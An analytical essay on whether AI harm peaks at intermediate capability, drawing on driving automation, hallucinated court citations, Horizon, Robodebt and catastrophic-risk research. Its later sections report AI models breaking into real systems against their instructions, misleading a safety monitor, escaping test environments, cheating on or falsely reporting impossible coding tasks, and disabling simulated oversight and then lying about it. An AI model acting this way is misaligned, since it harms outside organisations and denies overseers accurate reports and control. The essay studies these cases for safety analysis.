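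The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Beating it reduces harm if robotaxis replace typical drivers, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The IIHS study provides little evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo was quite likely to have none even if it were no safer.

### Whether crashes peak at partial automation

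Emergency braking reduces crashes, partial automation adds no convincing benefit, and Waymo's driverless cars crash much less than people do. Crash risk therefore appears to level off at partial automation rather than peak there, although the wide intervals around the estimates don't rule out an increase while the system is on.

Partial automation should have been a good candidate for a peak in danger. In Dell'Acqua's model, the danger is greatest where people are nearly perfect without help, and human drivers in the IIHS study had only about one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles. Drivers also stop paying attention, as laboratory experiments on monitoring suggest they would. Partial automation may prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes, or people may have used these early systems too little for either effect to show up.

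The Nissans and BMWs in Cicchino's study also date from 2013 to 2019. A more capable system that still needs supervision could be more dangerous, because drivers would see it fail less often and might use it for more of their journeys. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which works on city streets as well as highways, is the obvious example. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that NHTSA has stepped up its investigation of the software after a series of crashes, but without comparable mileage figures, those crashes are not evidence of a higher crash rate.

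The levels of automation are also a poor measure of capability. A Waymo car has better software than a 2017 Nissan as well as no driver, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A fairer test would run the same software on the same roads with and without a supervising driver. The driverless cars on the road are also a select group, since companies try to keep systems off public streets until they are good enough, and bad ones may not last. Fully automated cars look safe partly because Cruise's are no longer among them. A 2022 Ford running BlueCruise would surely have crashed far more often with no driver than it did with an inattentive one.

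### Why chatbots may behave differently

A serious driving error usually becomes obvious within seconds, when the car leaves its lane or hits something, while a chatbot's user may never discover a mistake. This should make it easier for drivers to learn how reliable their system is and for researchers to count the failures.

Drivers can also check the automation by watching the road, whereas chatbot users often have nothing to compare an answer with. But chatbot users may have hours to look an answer up, while a driver who looks away for five seconds can miss the only chance to brake.

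Fluency plays little part in driving. A smooth ride may reassure people much as smooth prose does, and a name like "Autopilot" can mislead them, but a car does not justify its decisions in words. Researchers can therefore use driving data to test whether people stop checking a system that usually works, but not whether people trust a system more because it sounds like an expert.

Human supervision is also easier to remove safely from a car than from a general-purpose chatbot. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and Quartz (2026) reports that they travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A chatbot's users choose what to ask it, and their next question may be of a kind its developer has not tested.

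## Recorded harms from fluent models and from crude systems

Crash records are useful because they can be compared with how far the cars drove. Nobody counts the decisions people base on chatbots' answers, so most evidence of harm outside driving comes from lists of individual incidents.

An error gets onto a list of recorded AI harms only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and makes it public. Suppose 1,000 people act on a chatbot's wrong tax advice, the tax office catches 50 of the errors, and two of the people caught tell a reporter about the chatbot. The list gains two entries. If reporters become twice as interested, it may gain four, although the harm is the same. The 950 errors that nobody caught never appear, though they matter most for estimating m, the missed-error share.

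### Overreliance in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 of its incidents from 2015 to 2025 for overreliance, which they defined as people relying on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Three language models labelled each report using the same instructions, and the researchers counted an incident only if all three labelled it as overreliance. One researcher then checked the labels.

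The number of overreliance incidents per year rose as AI spread, but their share of all reported incidents stayed roughly level. Requiring all three models to agree probably excluded some true cases. If each model recognised 90% of true cases and the models' misses were unrelated, all three would recognise only 73%. The definition may also include too many cases, since almost any error that does damage looks in hindsight as if it wasn't checked enough. It covers every kind of AI, so it includes both a driver who falls asleep with Autopilot on and a lawyer who trusts ChatGPT.

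A rising number of overreliance incidents, at a constant share of all reported incidents, does not show that harm peaks at intermediate capability. Suppose reported incidents rise from 100 a year to 400 and overreliance accounts for 30% both times, so overreliance incidents rise from 30 to 120. If people used AI ten times as much in the later year, overreliance incidents per use fell by 60%, but if they used it only twice as much, incidents per use doubled. The constant share can't show which happened, because it depends equally on how fast deepfake scams, biased decisions and other incidents increased.

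The calendar year is also a poor measure of capability, because people in 2025 used both very good and very bad systems. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim to have found a fall after the rise. They accept that the known cases of harm from language models are often isolated, and attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings provide better evidence than most incident reports because whether a cited case exists is a clear-cut fact, and the opposing side has good reason to check it. A language model can give an invented case a plausible name, date and page number in the correct format, so the citation looks real.

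The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the citations.

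Since April 2025, the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 1,455 in May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

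Most of those who filed the false material had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64 of his 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, though his list includes suspected and disputed cases. People without legal training may be less able to check a citation, but they may also use chatbots more.

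American courts have mostly been lenient. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 and orders to pay money in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Courts were harsher with lawyers who hid the problem. One appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and wrote that it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had admitted using AI and apologised.

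### Whether the number of cases is falling

Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is the closest match in the incident records to the rise and fall that the intermediate-peak claim predicts.

Part of the fall may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. The database listed only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, an increase of a third. If the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would have about 500 cases, more than the first quarter has now. The fourth quarter is on pace for only about 200, which would be hard to explain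 by delay alone, although it is also the quarter with the most decisions still to find.

Errors may also have become harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. One search will expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. If lawyers now file fewer invented cases and more misquoted ones, e may have fallen while m rose, and the database would overstate the improvement.

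Sometimes the judge misses the error too. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia order that an appeals court vacated because the judge had sided with someone whose citations were apparently invented by AI. It seems to be the first known ruling of its kind, and nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed. Even with the undetected cases, the total is probably tiny compared with all litigation, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, but Lee, who had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, still thinks it is significant.

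### Cases compared with use

Measuring whether each AI-assisted filing has become more dangerous would require dividing the number of cases of harm by the number of such filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes the best attempt so far to estimate the use of AI in court. In Santa Clara County, California, almost no complaints showed signs of AI-assisted drafting in 2022, but more than a third of those examined in 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for San Francisco. The figures for both counties exclude debt collection cases.

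These estimates are uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was almost certain, and on filings from before ChatGPT.

Over the longer period, recorded cases grew much faster than general chatbot use. Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026, a 26-fold increase. Over the same two years, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third to about half, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). This comparison can't show that AI became more dangerous per filing, because chatbot use may have grown far more in legal work than in general, and nobody was collecting cases systematically in 2024.

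The number of filings may also be growing. According to the legal newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy (2026) found in a working paper that more people have brought federal cases without a lawyer since generative AI arrived, and that they file more documents in each case. If AI-assisted filings kept increasing through 2026 while new hallucination cases levelled off, the rate of recorded cases per filing fell, although the courts would still have more documents to check.

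It is also hard to tell how capable the models responsible were. The database does not identify the AI tool in 466 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. About 30 to 40 cases name a product sold to lawyers. Such products search real legal documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These products are a plausible example of partly competent systems that professionals trust. Nobody has compared how often their users file false citations with how often ordinary chatbot users do.

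Researchers can count false references more fully in scientific papers than in court cases, because they can check every reference without waiting for an opponent to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated conservatively that authors cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025 alone. That is about one for every 755 references in the audit, and the rate for 2025 must be higher because the audit includes earlier years. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the false references when screening papers. The total is far larger than the number of court cases, which suggests that a list of detected incidents can leave out a great many, though a false reference in a paper usually does less damage than one in a lawsuit.

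### A poisoning

Harm to health is harder to trace. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks.

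The doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can be a sensible substitute in some cleaning products, so he may have received an answer that was correct for a different purpose and had no reason to think it was dangerous for his own.

This case became public because bromide poisoning is now so rare that the doctors had to find out where the bromide came from. If a chatbot had persuaded the man to take slightly too much of a common medicine, they might have treated him without asking about AI. One case report shows that this kind of harm can happen but gives almost no information about how often it does.

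### Wrong answers for voters

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by asking the questions themselves. When the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five models in 2024, half of the answers were inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because they had reached the models through interfaces meant for developers.

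Tests from 2026 give very different error rates. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked six models ordinary voters' questions about ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were inaccurate or outdated, including two from Meta's model that gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 18% of the answers were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers chose states with recent legal changes and controversies, so the average voter may get better answers. In a test described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

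States United found no errors in 402 responses from January and February 2026, compared with error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT the previous autumn. Part of the improvement came from Google replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links midway through the test, which leave little room for a false statement about a deadline. The 2026 round also covered fewer states.

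All of these tests measure e, how often the answers are wrong. None tracked voters, so they can't show how many people believed a wrong answer or lost their vote because of it. The second States United round does offer a clue about m. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its responses, so most users would have had to think of checking there themselves.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

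Some of the worst recorded harm from software involved no fluent language. In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If this figure was too high, money appeared to be missing, and the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmaster.

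In 2015, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Because of a fault, the screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again several times. Horizon recorded four transfers, and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

Courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on data from the Post Office's Horizon system, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's final report (2025). Sir Wyn Williams, who led the inquiry, wrote that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. He found that Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In 2019 a High Court judge found the original version of Horizon "not remotely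 robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

The subpostmasters often knew at once that something was wrong. But Horizon gave them no way to dispute a shortfall, and they had to accept the figures to keep trading. The helpline told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu, which ran the system, held the detailed records they needed to challenge the figures. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office, which investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself, failed to disclose evidence that Horizon was faulty.

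### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was cruder than Horizon. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. A person's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but tax records showed only annual earnings, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. They earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The formula would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were on benefits, and would produce a debt they didn't owe. It worked only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have.

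The government asked people to explain the difference between the two records, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't, it used the average. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such differences a year, but at the height of the scheme the government sent about 20,000 letters a week.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In its 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

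Some people challenged their debts successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so hardly anyone else with a debt could learn of them. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging before the scheme began. The scheme ran for four years even though the flaw was obvious to people who understood the formula.

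### Fluency or institutional authority

These two scandals suggest an alternative to the trust claim. Wrong output may do damage mainly because an institution acts on it and the people affected can't make the institution stop, regardless of how the output is worded.

Horizon and Robodebt show that a system needs neither fluent prose nor impressive abilities to do enormous harm. Official backing isn't necessary either, since no institution told the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca or the man who ate bromide to trust ChatGPT. These cases can't show whether fluency or official backing matters more, because people remember them for how badly they went.

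Changes within each scandal are better evidence that authority matters, because neither system became more or less fluent. Australia's government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and staff had investigated the differences. The damage grew when the government dropped most of that work and made people disprove the debts themselves. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it also conceded a case in the Federal Court. In Britain, 555 subpostmasters won in court only after pooling their claims and finding outside funding, which forced the Post Office to hand over documents.

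The scandals also show that the missed-error share, m, is ambiguous. A subpostmaster who noticed a false shortfall had caught the error in the ordinary sense, but the error still caused harm. For these systems, m has to include errors that somebody noticed but could not get corrected.

| | Fabricated citations | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (u) | Voluntary, with signs of AI in over a third of complaints examined in one county | Compulsory in every branch | Imposed on people on benefits |
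| Missed-error share (m) | Unknown, but opponents can check and have a reason to | Very high, because the Post Office rejected objections | High, because people had to disprove the debt |
| Cost of an error | A median of $3,000 when an American court made a lawyer pay | Debt, ruin or prison | About A$4,100 claimed per person, besides the distress |

Horizon and Robodebt did far more recorded damage than all the known cases of fabricated citations. The difference may partly reflect how hard people have looked for harm. Official inquiries into both scandals could compel witnesses and documents, and no one has investigated chatbots in that way. The courts also took some 20 years to start quashing convictions based on Horizon in large numbers, while ChatGPT has been public for only four years.

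Whether people can refuse to use a bad system matters most for the intermediate-peak claim. A plainly weak system is safe only if the people who can see its failings also have the power to reject it. If an institution applies a system to everyone and ignores their objections, u and m stay close to 1 whatever the error rate, so the weakest system does the most damage and there is no peak in the middle. Robodebt fits this description fairly well.

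Horizon is a harder case because it was partly competent rather than plainly weak. It handled a vast number of transactions correctly, and the Post Office used that record to defend it. If every branch had come up short every week, the Post Office could not have credibly blamed the subpostmasters. Partial competence may therefore protect a bad system by convincing its owner that it works, even when its users have stopped believing it.

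Stanford HAI notes that false citations have appeared in documents from district attorneys and judges. A defendant who receives such a document has to contend with both its polished legal prose and the authority of the office that issued it. The Georgia order that rested on apparently invented cases had both, but the losing side could appeal, and a higher court threw it out.

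## Whether catastrophic risk also peaks at intermediate capability

Horizon and Robodebt did great harm over many years, but Britain and Australia could eventually investigate the failures and overturn many of the decisions. A catastrophe might leave no chance to do either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts harm as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion.

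AI could contribute to harm on that scale in three main ways. In an accident, a system does harm by mistake. In deliberate misuse, people use a system to do harm. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add failing organisations and competition between developers, which can make all three more likely.

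Capability affects accidents, misuse and loss of control differently. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes per use, but it is also more useful to a criminal, because misuse causes harm when the system works. Loss of control requires a system that can defeat people's attempts to correct it. The case that catastrophic risk peaks at intermediate capability therefore depends mainly on accidents.

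The case for a peak at intermediate capability is roughly that weak systems fail visibly, so people have warning of their faults and give them few permissions. Better systems get broad permissions but still misjudge their situation, and they produce safety research that is convincing but wrong. Much better systems would make neither mistake. This last step is easy to overlook, but without it, risk would keep rising with capability.

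### Broad permissions and poor judgement

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Each run involved a single model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

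In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. It stopped attacking when it recognised the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack.

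These incidents show that a system can work unsupervised for many hours and still be badly wrong about where it is or what it may do. But nobody meant to connect these models to the internet, so the incidents don't show that people grant systems broad permissions because the systems seem competent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that comes closer, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. However, the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

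Serious cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. These figures can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because the model presumably had no chance to attack anything real in most of those transcripts.

### Partial competence or misalignment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that they also showed misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. It identified two forms: biased reasoning, in which the model favours evidence for carrying on, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when this could do harm.

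The difference matters for the last step of the argument. Greater capability should help a model that misunderstands its situation do better, but if a model could understand its situation and goes ahead anyway, greater capability may only make it better at carrying out the action.

Mythos 5 looks mainly like the second kind. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context. Stronger evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 looks more like partial competence, because it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model is somewhere between the two. It stopped once it understood, but it carried on in most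 reruns. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

Newer models took harmful actions less often in tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate tests on ordinary coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The simulations may not predict real-world behaviour, since the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

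Differences in training explain this better than capability does, although it resembles the falling side of a peak. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a job, and now calls the omission a mistake. When it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more training of this kind, the copy averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both versions started from the same point, so greater ability probably explains little of the improvement.

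The Mythos 5 incident also shows that convincing text can mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could see only the instructions, the actions and their results. The claim that everything was simulated apparently misled the monitor, much as long explanations make people more confident in wrong answers. Anthropic has since built monitors to block such behaviour as it happens, and these did catch it reliably.

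### Whether errors become less coherent

A stronger model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these by giving models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They split the error on each task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is what the model gets wrong on average, and variance is how much its attempts differ. If a model picks the same wrong answer 30 times, its error is all bias. If it picks a different option each time, much of its error is variance. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

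The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less coherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still substantially less coherent, though about equally accurate.

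Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. In the Qwen3 family, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. Their errors were less coherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. In a toy task, the researchers trained models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the models' size reduced bias much faster than variance.

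Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This does not mean such accidents will become more common. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, including 16 from variance, and a larger one has a score of 10, including 6 from variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 40% in the small model and 60% in the larger one, but the larger model has less variance and less bias.

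The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this technical measure is not what people normally mean by incoherence. A model could have a stable harmful goal and still pursue it differently each time. The main tests also used tasks with a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues accept that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

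In the Claude incidents, the research model behaved inconsistently, stopping in the original run but usually continuing in reruns. Mythos 5 was fairly consistent, doing serious harm in four-fifths of the simulated runs. Inconsistent errors are easier to correct when the output is an answer, because averaging several attempts cancels much of the variance, but an agent that has already acted in the world usually can't go back and try again.

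### Safety research that is convincing but wrong

An error in safety research could do much more damage than an error by one agent, because developers may rely on the research to decide whether a stronger system is safe to release. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and a leading plan is to have AI do more and more of it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes several ways people might misjudge the results. The AI might play to its evaluators' biases, cheat on the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. A developer can try again after some delay if a flaw like this spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, but may not get another chance if the flaw leads it to release a dangerous system.

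*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to sabotage the work. Training for human approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to notice, as in the experiments where such training made people accept more wrong answers. An AI's mistakes may also differ from human ones. Its arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow, and it can produce far more research than they have time to read.

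Individually sound studies can still lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose a new model starts with even odds of being dangerous, and each of ten reassuring papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 33%. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

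Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Developers have since replaced both models. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The tests show that models sometimes misrepresent their work when they can't do a task, but nobody has measured how often researchers accept false safety conclusions as a result.

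Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people are reasonably good at judging. AI could do a large amount of that work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. At this stage, it would also only need to match the best human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even routine experiments involve many small judgements about what to test and what the results mean.

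This is the best argument for a dangerous middle stage, when AI is good enough to convince its reviewers but not to be right. The danger may not pass as AI improves. More capable systems may do better research, but they will also have to assess more capable systems, and people will find their research harder to check.

### Whether weak systems give warning

Anthropic calls its own incidents and others from the summer of 2026 "valuable warning shots". It has since added tests for the same behaviours, monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and stricter requirements for outside testing partners. Visible failures can lead to better safeguards before a worse failure happens.

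But these warnings came late. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

Warnings may also become less reliable as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. This supports the claim that weak systems are safer, but it suggests that risk keeps rising beyond intermediate capability.

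### Fewer errors with higher stakes

As in the example of the two payment assistants, a system that makes fewer mistakes can do more harm if each mistake does much more damage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace that estimates both the likelihood and the severity of possible failures. There is little history of advanced AI to learn from, so the adapted method uses broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures.

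Suppose one system causes 100 accidents a year that each cost $1 million, for a total of $100 million. A stronger system has only a 1% chance of an accident each year, but the accident would cost $100 billion. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, ten times as much. It also has about a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without an accident, and by then people may have trusted it with even more.

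This pattern could still produce a peak eventually, because the harm from an accident has an upper limit, which is the death of everyone alive. Once a single error could do that much damage, further improvements in reliability would reduce the risk. But a system at that peak would have far more capability and authority than a chatbot that gives plausible but wrong advice.

### Deliberate misuse

Partial competence gives some protection against misuse, and a fluent wrong answer could even hinder a criminal. If a harmful project has ten steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an assistant that is right 70% of the time at each step would complete it about 3% of the time. At 90% reliability it would succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. People can check and repeat steps, so the real differences are probably smaller, but a more reliable assistant would still succeed more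 often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people attempt misuse, but not how much the AI helped them. Better models also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

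Developers generally treat danger as rising with capability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. These frameworks typically require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set capability threshold. Several developers added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

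Thresholds could create a small peak in risk. Suppose a model just below a threshold could give serious help with 9 harmful requests in 1,000, while a model just above it could help with 12 but has safeguards that block 90% of them. The weaker model would then assist with 9 and the stronger one with about 1. The peak would disappear if the developer applied the safeguards earlier. Safeguards protect less when developers release a model's weights, because users can remove them more easily and nobody can recall the model.

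### Loss of control

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could escape human control only if they had the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. The necessary abilities include hiding their behaviour, carrying out long-term plans and preventing people from stopping them. On the evidence available in late 2025, AI systems were not good enough at these things to escape control, though some had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it.

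A weak system with harmful goals would probably fail and be easy to correct. As systems improve, they become more able to cause harm, and they probably get more opportunities to do so because people give them more work. If risk were the product of ability, opportunity and harmful tendency, and the first two doubled, the tendency would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the risk level. Better alignment training might achieve this, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it. Experts disagree widely about this scenario. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

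People could also lose control without any system resisting, by handing over so many decisions that they no longer have much influence over the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. It is the closest large-scale counterpart to everyday overreliance, and it requires only that systems seem good enough to depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not permanent, since people may keep the power to reverse it. But as systems become more reliable, people have more reason to delegate and less practice at doing the work, so this risk need not fall as capability rises either.

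### What experts expect

The experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025 estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, both if organisations and governments add no new protections and if they take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | No new protections | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
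| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons development, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to everyday errors, ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. The experts seem to regard overreliance as a real problem but not a likely cause of catastrophe, although flawed safety research could contribute to several of the risks they ranked higher.

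The percentages deserve little weight. Even with practical measures, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which suggests that the survey's format or its choice of experts pushed the estimates up. The estimates also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, since a $100 billion financial loss is far more likely than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts also never compared weaker systems with stronger ones, so their answers show which dangers worry them most but not at what level of capability those dangers would peak.
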